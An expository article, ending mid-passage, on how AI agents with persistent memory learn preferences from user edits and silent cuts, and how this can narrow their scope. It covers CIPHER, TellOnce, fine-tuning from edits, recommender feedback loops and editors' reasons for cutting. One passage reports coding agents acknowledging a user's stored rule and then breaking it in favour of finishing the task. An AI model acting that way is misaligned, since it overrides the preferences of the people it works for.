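# How agents with persistent memory can narrow their scope by learning from user edits

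## An agent that learns from an editor's cuts

Many AI agents regularly produce the same kind of work for the same person, such as a morning briefing or a weekly digest. Some keep notes on what the person deleted or rewrote, so that the next issue needs less correction. This can also make the output narrower over time, because the user can't react to items the agent no longer shows. Researchers have long studied a similar problem in recommender systems, the software that picks films, products and news stories for individual users. It is much less clear whether the problem also arises when an agent learns from one editor, a few deletions at a time.

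Recurring briefings are already consumer products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for some paying customers in September 2025, with five to ten cards a day that drew on the user's earlier conversations, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). Google introduced its own Daily Brief in May 2026 and made it free in the United States that September, as Li reported in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026). OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* that the assistant would remember users' feedback for next time. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists stored memories, thumbs up or down on a card, and direct requests about topics among the signals the product uses. A thumbs-down at least shows that the user disliked the card, but an editor who deletes a paragraph without explanation gives an agent much less information.

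### The weekly digest

Suppose an agent writes a weekly digest of policy news. Each week it gathers about a hundred items from twenty topics, such as housing, transport and energy, picks ten, and writes a paragraph on each. An editor reads the draft, deletes about two items without giving reasons, and sends out the rest. The agent compares its draft with what went out and adds a line or two to a notes file, which it reads before writing the next issue.

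Here, an *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as an autonomous system that joins a language model to external tools and works step by step in an open-ended environment that includes the user. A *run* is one complete execution of the task, such as producing one issue of the digest. The *candidate pool* is the hundred items the agent could have used that week. To *surface* an item is to include it in the output, where the editor can see it and react.

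An *edit* is any change that the user makes to the output before using it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that edits are attractive as feedback because people make them anyway, so nobody has to pay annotators to rank alternative drafts. A *cut* is an edit that only deletes text and comes with no stated reason. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked volunteers to adapt machine-written summaries for a given audience, and a common revision was to remove parts without rephrasing anything.

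The notes file is the agent's *persistent memory*, meaning text or records that it keeps between runs and reads before acting. Gao and colleagues do not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. They argue that retraining a model for every user would cost too much and could undo the safety testing done before release. In a chat product, persistent memory can be a page about the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, shows users a summary of what it has stored about them and lets them correct or dismiss details.

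A *stored preference* is a sentence or rule in memory that states what the user wants, usually as inferred by the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives a simple example. A user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the three records become one, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That inference is fairly safe because the user supplied the right answer three times and there are few other ways to read the corrections. Inferring a preference from a deleted news item is less safe, because the deletion doesn't show what the user wanted instead.

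### The loop, step by step

The agent surfaces items for the digest, and the editor cuts some of them. The agent infers a preference from the cuts, stores it, and retrieves it before surfacing items again. Some information is lost at each step of this cycle. Suppose the editor deletes an item on rural bus subsidies from issue 14.

1. *Surface.* The agent puts ten of the hundred items into the draft, and the editor never sees the other ninety. With ten places and twenty topics, at least ten topics are missing from any issue.
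2. *Cut.* The editor deletes the bus item. Perhaps the story was old, or the paragraph was dull, or the issue was running long, or the editor has no interest in transport. The reason stays in the editor's head. The eight surviving items are hardly clearer, since some may be excellent and others merely not worth the trouble of deleting.
3. *Infer.* The model guesses at the reason and writes "The editor is not interested in transport." Gao and colleagues, whose algorithm CIPHER performs this step, warn that edits do not express the preference behind them and allow diverse interpretations. The agent now has one interpretation and has dropped the rest.
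4. *Store.* The sentence goes into the notes file, often without the occasion that gave rise to it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of agent memory: a disposition that many interactions confirm and an incidental observation enter in the same form, so the agent cannot weigh one against the other. A guess from a single cut looks just like a conclusion from twenty.
5. *Retrieve.* Before issue 15 the agent reads the file and applies the sentence. What counts now is the *scope* of the preference, the range of tasks, topics and times to which the agent applies it. This sentence has no limits, so it covers rail strikes as well as bus subsidies, and next year as well as next week. *TellOnce* (2026), a work on coding agents, treats scope as a problem in its own right even where the user has explicitly corrected the agent. The digest editor has said nothing.
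6. *Surface again.* Issue 15 contains no transport item. The editor cannot delete one, and has no occasion to ask for one back. The sentence in the file therefore meets neither confirmation nor contradiction, and it is still there for issue 16.

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for the memory part of this cycle. Writing turns the interaction history H into a memory M = W(H). Retrieval selects the entries relevant to the current request q, r = R(M, q), and the model answers from q and r. Anything W leaves out therefore cannot affect the answer, however plain it was in H. If the file keeps the verdict on transport but not the deleted paragraph, the agent cannot tell on a later run that the paragraph was badly written.

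Du stresses that an agent's decisions determine what goes into memory and that the contents of memory shape later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps. In the digest, a mistaken dislike is harder to correct than a mistaken liking. Suppose the agent had made the opposite mistake and noted that the editor loves transport. The next issue would carry three or four transport items, the editor would delete most of them, and the agent would have grounds to correct the note. A mistaken dislike produces no such evidence, because the agent leaves out the items the editor would have kept. This asymmetry follows from the structure of the loop and needs no experiment to establish, provided that the editor keeps editing and the agent acts on its notes.

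The underlying problem is *one-sided feedback*, meaning that the agent gets feedback only on items it surfaced and never on items it left out. A designer can reduce most of the other losses, for example by asking the editor for a reason or by keeping the deleted text next to the note. The loss at the first step is unavoidable because a digest has to leave out some of the hundred items.

The agent also gets little evidence. Over fifty issues, or about a year, it handles 5,000 candidates and surfaces 500, of which the editor cuts 100. If these are spread evenly across topics, each topic gets 25 surfaced items and five cuts. The editor doesn't react to the 4,500 candidates that the agent leaves out.

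### Terms from recommender systems

*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) describes a recommender system as software that chooses the most suitable items to show an individual user. A content-based system suggests items similar to those the user liked before. Collaborative filtering also uses other users' reactions, assuming that people who agreed in the past will tend to agree again. The digest agent is closer to a content-based system because it has only one editor.

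Feedback in these systems can be explicit, such as a star rating, or implicit, such as a view or a purchase. Castells and Jannach note that implicit data usually contain no negative values, since an item the user didn't buy is just a missing entry. With the digest, by contrast, the agent sees what the editor rejects and has to guess what the editor approves of.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs determine the feedback it receives, and that feedback determines its later outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide the loop in recommender systems into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving recommendations, which then influence what users do next. They also caution against treating a lack of interaction as dislike, since the user may not have known the item existed. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber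 (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguish two loops. In the first, the system learns from reactions to its own recommendations, so its data grow lopsided. In the second, users' preferences change in response to what the system recommends. For the digest, the first loop would skew the notes file, and the second would change what the editor prefers.

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to over-recommend items that already have many interactions. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually measure an item's popularity by counting interactions such as ratings, clicks and purchases. Popular items get more exposure, which brings them more interactions and makes them even more popular. But the survey also notes that some items are popular because they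 are better or cheaper, or because they appeal to more people, so a skewed distribution doesn't prove that the recommender is at fault. For example, a digest that runs more housing stories than fisheries stories may have the right balance.

*Preference drift* is a change over time in what the user wants. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (2018) gives the example of a viewer who likes romantic or action films when young and moves towards drama with age. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) contrast such natural drift with drift that the recommender induces. As a stand-in for natural drift, they use how a user's preferences would change if the recommender showed items at random.

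*Exploration* means showing something that the current estimate does not favour, in order to learn. Its opposite, exploitation, means showing what currently looks best. *IncVNM* (2026) describes the trade-off between them. More varied products reveal more about the user's preferences, which may help later, but they may make today's recommendations worse. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls exploration the key to breaking feedback loops. In the digest, the agent could explore just by giving one of the ten places to a transport story despite the note in the file.

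None of this automatically applies to the digest. The platform that Su and colleagues describe serves billions of users and narrows billions of videos to a few hundred candidates before ranking them. The digest has one editor, two cuts a week and a text file. Some of these differences should help, since an editor can open a text file and delete a false sentence. Others look like disadvantages, because with so little evidence, a single misreading can determine whether a whole topic is kept or dropped.

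The question is whether feedback loops, popularity bias and preference drift arise when an agent with persistent memory learns from a few cuts per run, and if so, what its builders, operators and auditors can do about them. No published experiment appears to have run the whole loop with real editors, so an answer has to combine measurements of separate steps with what follows from the algorithms, and some of it will be conjecture.

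### Three outcomes with the same log

Suppose that by issue 40 the editor has gone from cutting two items an issue to cutting none. Each week the agent surfaces ten items and the editor keeps them all. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The agent may have learned what the editor wants. The digest now draws on twelve of the twenty topics, the same twelve the editor would have chosen from all twenty.

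The agent may instead have narrowed. *Narrowing* is a lasting drop in the variety of what the agent surfaces, beyond what the user wants. In that case, the digest draws on the same twelve topics, but the editor would have kept a good transport story in many of those weeks and does not know that any existed. Tan and colleagues give the example of a user who has expressed frustration with immigration and later asks an assistant for local news. Because the assistant has stored that frustration in memory, it may keep suggesting negative stories about people from abroad and pass over other important issues. They compare this to the filter bubble, recommender researchers' term for a user's confinement to content that matches earlier choices.

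The remaining possibility is that the editor has stopped editing, from lack of time, from trust, or because earlier cuts seemed to make no difference. Weak items then go out along with the good ones, and the notes file may be full of mistakes that nobody is correcting any more.

Gröner and Chiou faced a version of this problem in their experiment, where participants might leave a summary unchanged either because it was good or because they put little effort into revising it. They assumed that the first summary always needed some editing, so they excluded 16 participants who had left it untouched. The operator of a running digest can't make that assumption at issue 40, when a successful agent should produce a draft that needs no edits.

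The usual measure of success does not help either. Gao and colleagues score an agent by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) needed to turn the draft into the user's version. An unedited draft scores zero, and the agent tries to minimize the total over all runs. This is a sensible measure of the work an agent saves, but all three outcomes bring the score to zero, and it reaches zero fastest when the editor has given up.

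The three can also occur together. The agent may be right about fisheries and wrong about transport while the editor is tired of both. The editor's interests can also drift. If the editor has seen no transport news for a year and no longer cares about it, the digest fits the editor's wishes, though it may have helped to form them. Whether that counts as learning or narrowing depends on whether the digest is judged by what the editor wants today or by what the same editor would have wanted after a year of fuller issues. Even if today's wishes are the standard, the log isn't enough to decide, because it contains no reactions to anything the agent left out.

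## Turning an edit into a stored preference

Whether the digest's agent learns from the user's cuts or narrows its scope depends largely on what it writes in its notes after each one. Gao and colleagues developed a detailed method for writing such notes. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference, which could be put into words, drives all of the user's edits in a given context, and that an agent that knew this preference would need the fewest corrections. CIPHER is their algorithm for guessing the preference.

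### CIPHER, line by line

In run t, the agent receives a context x_t, such as an article to summarize. It also has a history D, initially empty, that pairs each past context with a preference.

1. *Retrieve.* The agent converts x_t into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the k past contexts with the most similar vectors. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. *Merge.* If k is 1, the agent takes the one retrieved preference as it stands. Otherwise a model call condenses the k preferences into a single one, f_t. In the first run f_t is empty.
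3. *Generate.* The agent writes a draft y_t from x_t and f_t.
4. *Observe.* The user turns y_t into y′_t, or leaves it alone, in which case the two are equal.
5. *Measure.* The cost c_t is the edit distance in tokens between y_t and y′_t.
6. *Infer or copy.* If c_t exceeds a tolerance δ, another model call produces the preference that best explains the change. If c_t is at or below δ, the agent makes no such call and reuses f_t, the preference it has just applied.
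7. *Store.* The agent adds the vector of x_t and the resulting preference to D. The draft and the edit don't go in.

The tolerance rule sensibly avoids asking the model to explain an edit that hardly exists. The model would infer that the user has no preference, which is wrong when the draft was good because it followed one. But the rule also treats a lack of edits as agreement. Suppose the digest agent ran on CIPHER and had noted that the editor is not interested in transport. Issue 15 has no transport item and comes back unedited, so the agent stores the same preference again for issue 15, and then for issue 16. Storing it repeatedly is one way a mistaken note can become harder to overturn, and this also happens when the editor has stopped reading.

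Edit distance also measures how much text changes, regardless of how important the change is. If the editor changes "approved" to "rejected", the distance is about one token, and an agent with a tolerance of five would count that draft as a success. Deleting a sound but unnecessary paragraph gives a distance of a hundred tokens.

When Gao and colleagues prompt the model to explain an edit, they ask for a short phrase describing the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", and only for preferences that are widely used. This wording pushes the model towards general answers. When they prompt it to merge stored preferences, they introduce the list as preferences "successfully being used" for similar documents. That is true of entries copied under the tolerance rule, but an entry inferred from an edit may never have shaped a draft, and the merging model can't distinguish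 the two.

### What the 2024 experiment measured

Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails from notes. GPT-4, now several generations old, played both the agent and the user. The simulated user's preference depended on the document's source. For example, news articles had to be rewritten as playful stories for young children, and Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points. The documents came from five sources for summaries and four for emails, in equal numbers and mixed order, and the agent was never told the source.

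The simulated user first judged whether the draft satisfied the preference, and rewrote it only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added the judging step because GPT-4, when simply told to edit, always changed something.

The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three repetitions. MPNET and BERT are the language models that supplied the vectors for retrieval.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
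|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred anew each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five most similar past edits shown to the model (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

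CIPHER reduced the simulated user's edits by about a third on summaries and by 73% on emails, though these best results come from different variants of CIPHER. The user still had to make four to five times as many edits as when the agent knew the true preference.

A lower edit cost doesn't show that the agent understood the user, so Gao and colleagues also scored the inferred preferences directly. For each round, they used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare f_t with the true preference of every source. They counted the round as correct if f_t was closest to the preference of the current document's source. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time on summaries and 25% on emails. CIPHER's variants were correct 48% to 57% of the time on summaries and 36% to 49% on emails.

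This test is coarse. The true preference for Wikipedia pages was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", but a note that mentioned only bullet points would pass if it was closer to that preference than to the other four. A note with a false clause could pass too. In the digest, "not interested in transport" and "not interested in old transport stories" would probably get similar scores, although the first removes a whole topic and the second removes hardly anything.

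Higher accuracy did not reliably come with a lower edit cost. Of the four CIPHER variants, k = 1 with BERT had the highest accuracy and the highest edit cost on both tasks. The variant with the lowest edit cost on emails, 8,391, also had the lowest accuracy there, 0.36. With three repetitions, these differences may be partly noise, but they give little support for treating a falling edit cost as proof that the notes are right.

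Only about 26% of the contexts that CIPHER retrieved for an email came from the same source as that email, which is what random picks from four equally common sources would give. Preferences taken from random contexts should match the current source about a quarter of the time, but CIPHER's matched more often. Gao and colleagues don't explain this, so it's unclear why emails needed so much less editing. Retrieval worked much better on summaries, where 66% to 82% of the retrieved contexts came from the same source.

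In a manual review of the failures on summaries, most arose when the model inferred a preference from a single edit. For example, it often missed that the user wanted short sentences, even when the edits plainly showed it. Other errors came from merging retrieved notes. When some notes mentioned second-person narrative and others only narrative, the merged preference often left out the second person. Merging could also turn several notes about bus subsidies into one about transport, though nobody has measured this effect with topics.

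People took part only in a small check, in which three of them edited 20 summaries to fit a preference that the researchers had assigned. The total distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's drafts and 98 for drafts written with the true preference. Because the preference was assigned, even this check provides little evidence about editors who have their own reasons for making changes. The experiment also covered only how to write, not how to choose what to include, which is the digest agent's other job.

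### What to keep, and where

The simplest alternative to inferring a preference and storing it as a sentence is to keep the edit itself. The agent stores its draft with the user's version, and shows the model the most similar pairs before it writes again. The agent doesn't have to settle on one explanation for an edit, and a better model can reread the old edits later. On summaries, this method beat an agent that didn't learn by a wide margin, but on emails it made little difference. It used about three to six times as many tokens as CIPHER with k = 1. It also gives the user no short statement of the preference to read and correct. Gröner and Chiou later tested both designs with human volunteers. Their prompt told the model to "strongly emphasize" the preferences it had inferred, which is risky if the inference is a guess.

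Storing inferred preferences as sentences takes little effort, and the sentences are easy to read. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) takes this approach furthest. Its agent keeps a folder of plain text files, chooses which to read by their names, and rewrites them after each round of feedback. Gallego instructs the agent to generalize and not to dwell on concrete examples. In one illustration, it turns a complaint that paragraph 2 lacked a certain kind of imagery into a principle for all later texts. In a sequence of 12 mixed writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without it. But the feedback came from another model that applied a fixed rubric and gave its reasons in words. Turning one complaint into a principle is safe when the rubric stays the same and the complaint names the fault. When an editor cuts a passage, the cut doesn't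 name the fault, and the editor may apply different standards next time.

An agent can combine these two designs by storing each sentence with the edit that prompted it. The sentence stays short enough to use, and someone can still check it against the edit. The extra storage for a weekly digest is trivial.

*Promptile* (2026) instead lets the user react to the stored preference itself. It suggests reusable fragments of past prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. A fragment that users often reject in a certain situation gets lower priority in similar ones, and a revised fragment replaces the original. For the digest, the agent would show the editor the line about transport, and the editor could reject it even in a week with no transport stories.

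#### One profile or many

The two methods in the table that learned a single preference for all contexts did 35% and 20% worse on summaries than no learning at all. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single preference pushes the model towards one style more strongly than its defaults would, so the user has more to undo when that style is wrong. For example, a user who wants bullet points has more to change in a summary written for children than in a default one.

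This is good evidence that a preference applied too widely can be worse than having none. It's weaker evidence that every agent needs separate entries for each context, because the experimenters built in preferences that conflict between sources. On emails, where the preferences clashed less, both single-preference methods did better than no learning. For an editor who always wants short paragraphs, one entry is enough.

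For a recurring task, a designer also has to decide what counts as a context. If it is the whole weekly pool of a hundred items, all issues look much alike, so retrieving the five nearest ones does little to distinguish relevant issues from the rest. If each news item is its own context, a note inferred from the bus story will be retrieved mainly for similar stories. That limits the damage if the note is wrong, but only if the note isn't worded to cover all of transport.

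#### Notes or weights

An agent's builders can also train the model on edits, which stores the preference in the weights instead of a file. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) began the theoretical study of this option. It describes several ways to use a single edit as a training example. The model can learn to imitate the user's version, to prefer that version to its own draft, or to predict the edit distance and then write texts for which the prediction is low.

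Imitation works well if users fix everything in a single edit. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal text in one edit, and D the distance between the original model's behaviour and the ideal. Misra and colleagues prove a bound in which imitation can leave an error of the order of (1 − γ) × D, however much data there is. This error can arise because a model that imitates half-corrected texts learns to write them. Learning from comparisons avoids it, since a half-corrected text is still better than the draft, but the logged edits must cover the range of texts the model might write. Predicting the edit distance works well when that distance follows a simple pattern.

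Their experiment used the two tasks of Gao and colleagues, with a "strong" simulated user who enforced every part of a preference and a "weak" one who enforced a random subset each time. The untrained model's summaries needed about 0.95 edits per word. Imitation reduced this to 0.54 when trained on the strong user's edits, but only to 0.93 when trained on the weak user's. Training on comparisons gave 1.08 with the strong user's edits and 0.83 with the weak user's. Combining the two methods worked far better, giving 0.21 and 0.36. On emails, however, the combination only matched comparisons alone with the strong user's edits (both about 0.34), and did much worse with the weak user's, at 0.49 against 0.34. They did not test learning from predicted cost.

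A digest editor who makes two cuts an issue is a more extreme case of the weak user. The guarantees for imitation and comparisons don't cover an editor who only cuts, because their proofs rest on two assumptions that such an editor breaks. The first is that if a user sometimes edits text A into text B, the reverse edit also has some chance of happening, in a ratio that reflects which text is better. Someone who only deletes never makes the reverse edit. The second is that any draft has some chance of becoming the ideal text in one edit, but no deletion can add a transport story that the agent left out.

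The method also needs more data than a single editor can produce. Misra and colleagues trained on 20,000 logged summaries and 10,000 logged emails. A weekly digest would take about 200 years to produce 10,000 drafts, or 20 years if each of its ten items counted separately. A company could pool edits from many customers, but the model would then learn what those customers have in common. For one person's taste, notes are the practical choice, and the person can read them.

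### Which corrections should last

CIPHER has to explain every edit above the tolerance. *TellOnce* can use a much stricter test for what to store because its users correct a coding agent in words.

The system first checks each user message for possible lasting corrections, and looks further when in doubt. It then reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. A model records what the user rejects, what remains acceptable and what general behaviour the correction may imply, with exact quotations. The system treats this record only as a hypothesis, which it compares in a separate step with the user's own words and the existing rules. If a reference is still unclear, it looks up up to five earlier excerpts and tries once more. If it still can't determine what behaviour the user wants or where it should apply, it creates no rule.

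The paper's examples show the difference between one-time instructions and lasting rules. "Refactor this file" is a task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a constraint that ends with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project the first time the user says it. Likewise, a request for detail changes a stored preference for brevity if the user says "from now on", but not if they say "this time".

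The system stores each rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the feedback that supports it. A new correction can revise or replace an old rule instead of adding another one, and an exception stays attached to the rule it limits. The system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. It then decides how to use each rule.

| Status of the rule | When it applies | Shown to the agent | Checked |
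|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by code | A general rule without exceptions that a program can test, such as a word limit | Yes | Yes |
| Checked by a model | Compliance takes interpretation | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance only | The meaning is clear but no check proved reliable | Yes | No |
| Inactive | The meaning remains ambiguous | No | No |

Before activating a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, and a second model call labels them without access to the expected answers. If any label differs from the expected answer, the system blocks the check and can revise it for up to three rounds. It retries inactive rules at the next two library updates and once more at the end of training.

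The entry test did well on 192 instructions that the researchers wrote around 24 recurring corrections. It rejected all 48 that were meant for one task only, held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply, and admitted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. Wording the rules was harder, and two judges agreed that the extracted rule kept the intended meaning in 105 of those 120 cases. Results also depended on the model, as Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

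Under the same standard, the digest agent would never learn from an editor who only deletes, because every update must rest on the user's own words and a cut contains none. *TellOnce* would therefore write no rule even after twenty deleted bus stories, whereas CIPHER would write one after the first. As a compromise, the agent could store a note such as "Cut the bus subsidy item from issue 14, reason unknown" and not act on it until the editor explains or a pattern appears. This borrows the idea of the inactive rule, and nobody has tested it on silent cuts.

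### Having a preference and following it

An agent can also learn too little from an edit. *TellOnce* tested this with about two months of one user's work with coding agents. From 32 long transcripts, it extracted 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and set aside 19 of them as test tasks, with 29 preferences to check. Six models attempted these tasks. The instructions never mentioned the preferences, so the models could know of them only from memory.

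Without memory, the models satisfied 31.6% of the checks. With Mem0, a widely used system that extracts memories from past conversations and retrieves the relevant ones, they satisfied 42.5%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to retrieval, since Mem0 supplied at most five memories per task. But retrieval doesn't explain all of them, because compliance rose only to 55.0% when the models were given all the rules directly, and to 54.0% when they were given just the relevant ones. Sometimes a model acknowledged a rule or repeated it in its plan and then broke it, and sometimes it treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

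Explicit conditions and checks during the work raised compliance to 70.1%. The absolute figures reflect one person's preferences, many of them chores such as deleting temporary files, so they don't carry over to a digest. A larger test with three simulated users showed the same pattern. On ClawArena, a set of office-style tasks for agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 73.6% of test questions with the best rival memory system and in 34.7% with *TellOnce*. Showing the model the selected rules as plain text lowered the rate to 49.8%, and the checks accounted for the remaining reduction.

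Users want agents to follow stored preferences more reliably when those preferences are right, but better compliance also makes a wrong preference harder to correct. An agent that sometimes ignores "not interested in transport" will occasionally include a transport story, and if the editor keeps it, the agent has its first evidence against the note. An agent that checks every draft against the note will never get that evidence. Builders who make their agents more obedient to stored preferences should therefore be stricter about what they store. It is unknown how often models disregard a rule that excludes a topic, and such a rule may well be easier to follow than one that requires remembering to clean up files.

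### Products that learn from edits

Several companies sell agents that learn this way, mostly for email. According to Fyxer's *Work with drafts*, as of November 2026 its email assistant treats every draft that a customer approves or edits as a signal, and over time picks up small changes such as a different sign-off. Fyxer advises customers to edit drafts lightly rather than delete them or rewrite them from scratch, because a full rewrite gives the product little to learn from. Lindy's *Email drafting* similarly promises that its product learns from fixes customers make to a draft before sending it.

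Fyxer generates style instructions from a customer's recent emails, and the customer can edit them in the settings. Its guide doesn't describe a similar list of what the product has learned from edits. A customer who suspects that Fyxer has learned the wrong lesson can write an instruction to counter it, but has no entry to delete.

Opally's *Learning*, as of January 2026, describes a more open design. The email assistant extracts rules from the messages a user sends and from ratings of its drafts. A table lists each rule's origin, its date, how many times the assistant has applied it, and whether it covers one person or the whole company. Users can delete or merge rules. They can the table to find a false rule, but it has no column for the message behind each rule, and a high usage count means only that the assistant kept applying the rule. "Scope" here refers to whose emails a rule affects,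 not which topics or situations it covers.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, its coding agent: instructions that the user writes, and an "auto memory" that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. FreeAcademy's *Memory and Auto-Memory*, a third-party course, explains that Claude's notes are plain text files that users can open and edit. The agent loads its memory at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic warns that Claude treats it as context, not enforced configuration, so Claude may not always follow a stored preference. Anthropic recommends a separate mechanism for blocking an action outright.

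Opally also gives administrators a score for how much of each draft remains in the sent email, and rates 95% or more as excellent. A team that has stopped correcting its drafts would also get that rating.

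## Reading what a cut means

An editor who rewrites a paragraph shows the agent what was wrong and how to fix it. If the digest's editor had replaced the paragraph on rural bus subsidies with one sentence giving the new budget figure, the agent could infer that the editor wanted the topic covered more briefly. Deleting the paragraph leaves almost every possible reason open, including an unwelcome topic, a weak source or a shortage of space.

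### Why editors cut

The best record of one editor's reasons comes from a week in February 1949, when the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest kept every news agency story he rejected. At the end of each night, he wrote his reason on each story if he could remember it. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, counted 1,333 reasons.

| Reason | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
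| No room, or too late to fit | 640 | 48% |
| Waiting for a later version or development | 172 | 13% |
| Not interesting | 104 | 8% |
| Dull or vague writing | 80 | 6% |
| Too far away or too regional | 76 | 6% |
| Too much on the subject already | 62 | 5% |
| "Never use" | 23 | 2% |
| Everything else | 176 | 13% |

After one cut, the digest agent wrote down something closest to "never use", which is among the rarest reasons in the table. Almost half of the notes are about space. The editor gave that reason more often the later a story arrived in the evening, so a story he rejected at eleven might have made the front page at half past seven.

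His reasons weren't stable either. Three agencies sent him the same statement by a cardinal on the same night. He marked the first version "Would pass, propaganda itself", the second "No space—pure propaganda" and the third just "Would pass". An agent that saw only the last rejection couldn't tell that the statement had annoyed him.

This was one man in one week, and he could print only about a tenth of what he received. The digest's editor starts from ten items that the agent has already picked, so lack of space probably explains fewer of the cuts, though it still explains some. For *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) interviewed and observed 16 wire editors in Wisconsin and found that their editing mostly consisted of adjusting stories for length. Most admitted that they "butchered" copy by removing paragraphs from the bottom. Only five said they sometimes cut paragraphs from the middle because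 the details seemed unimportant. An agent learning from the other eleven editors' cuts would mainly have learned where in a story the cut paragraphs were.

Editors also act on information the agent doesn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit based on information the product never received, such as an unrecorded conversation with the patient. The estimate is rough. A model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 by hand and found the flags right 80% of the time.

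If the digest's editor deletes a story because a colleague mentioned it at lunch, the edit looks to the agent like any other deletion, whereas when a clinician adds a lab result, the missing information at least appears on the page.

Jeong and colleagues use the term "condensation" for deleting text that is correct but not essential. In their instructions for simulating such edits, a passage qualifies if it repeats something, adds nothing to the understanding of the patient, or is a wordy account of a fact already stated briefly. A writer should learn something different from each of these, but the deletion looks the same in all three cases. Deciding whether an edit reflects one person's taste or a general improvement is even harder. On 25 simulated edits, their model agreed with experts 52% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on only 16.

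### When the editor changes nothing

Methods that learn from edits need some assumption about drafts that users leave unchanged. Misra and colleagues assume that a user will typically edit a response they find unsatisfactory, and CIPHER's tolerance rule depends on the same assumption.

People often leave an AI's draft unchanged, even when it is meant to express their own opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to each write paragraphs on three political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the person had to edit that version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. Most changes were minor, with a median similarity to the original of 0.96, where 1 means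 identical. The researchers had planned to analyse the size of the edits, but analysed whether people edited at all because edits were "much rarer and smaller than we had anticipated".

Writers often left the AI's text unchanged because they approved of it. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version, including any edits they had made, to their own paragraph. But approving of a text as a whole doesn't mean approving of everything in it. The writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme, yet readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about such effects before they edited did not reliably change how often they made edits.

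These participants had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues expect that people might edit more when the text matters to them. By contrast, clinicians in live trials seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026). An untouched draft therefore means something different in each setting, and an agent's operator can't rely on a rate measured in another.

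Haste is another possibility. When asked why they did so little editing, almost all of Gieber's wire editors blamed lack of time, and most admitted that their quick decisions probably led to errors. Participants in Gröner and Chiou's experiment rated how well each draft suited its audience, from 0 to 100, before revising it. The correlation between that rating and the amount of editing was only −0.32, so the amount of editing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

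### Simulated editors and human ones

Gröner and Chiou ran the same kind of task first with simulated users and then with people, and the two sets of results conflict. Their study is the closest anyone has come to testing preference learning from real edits over repeated runs.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the summaries in both halves and also played the simulated users. Each simulated user had one audience to write for, such as young children watching television or busy managers. The researchers compared three methods. The baseline learned nothing. The second method showed the model the last five drafts with the user's revisions. The third, "rolling preferences", kept a written list of what the user seemed to want and updated it after every summary. Each method was run three times for each of four audiences, for a total of 36 sequences of 20 summaries.

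Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edited summary but didn't improve further over the rest of the sequence. For managers, though, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were already about as good as the personalized ones.

For the second half, the researchers recruited 76 people and gave each of them ten summaries and one of two audiences. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people: nine with the baseline, 13 with the examples and eight with rolling preferences.

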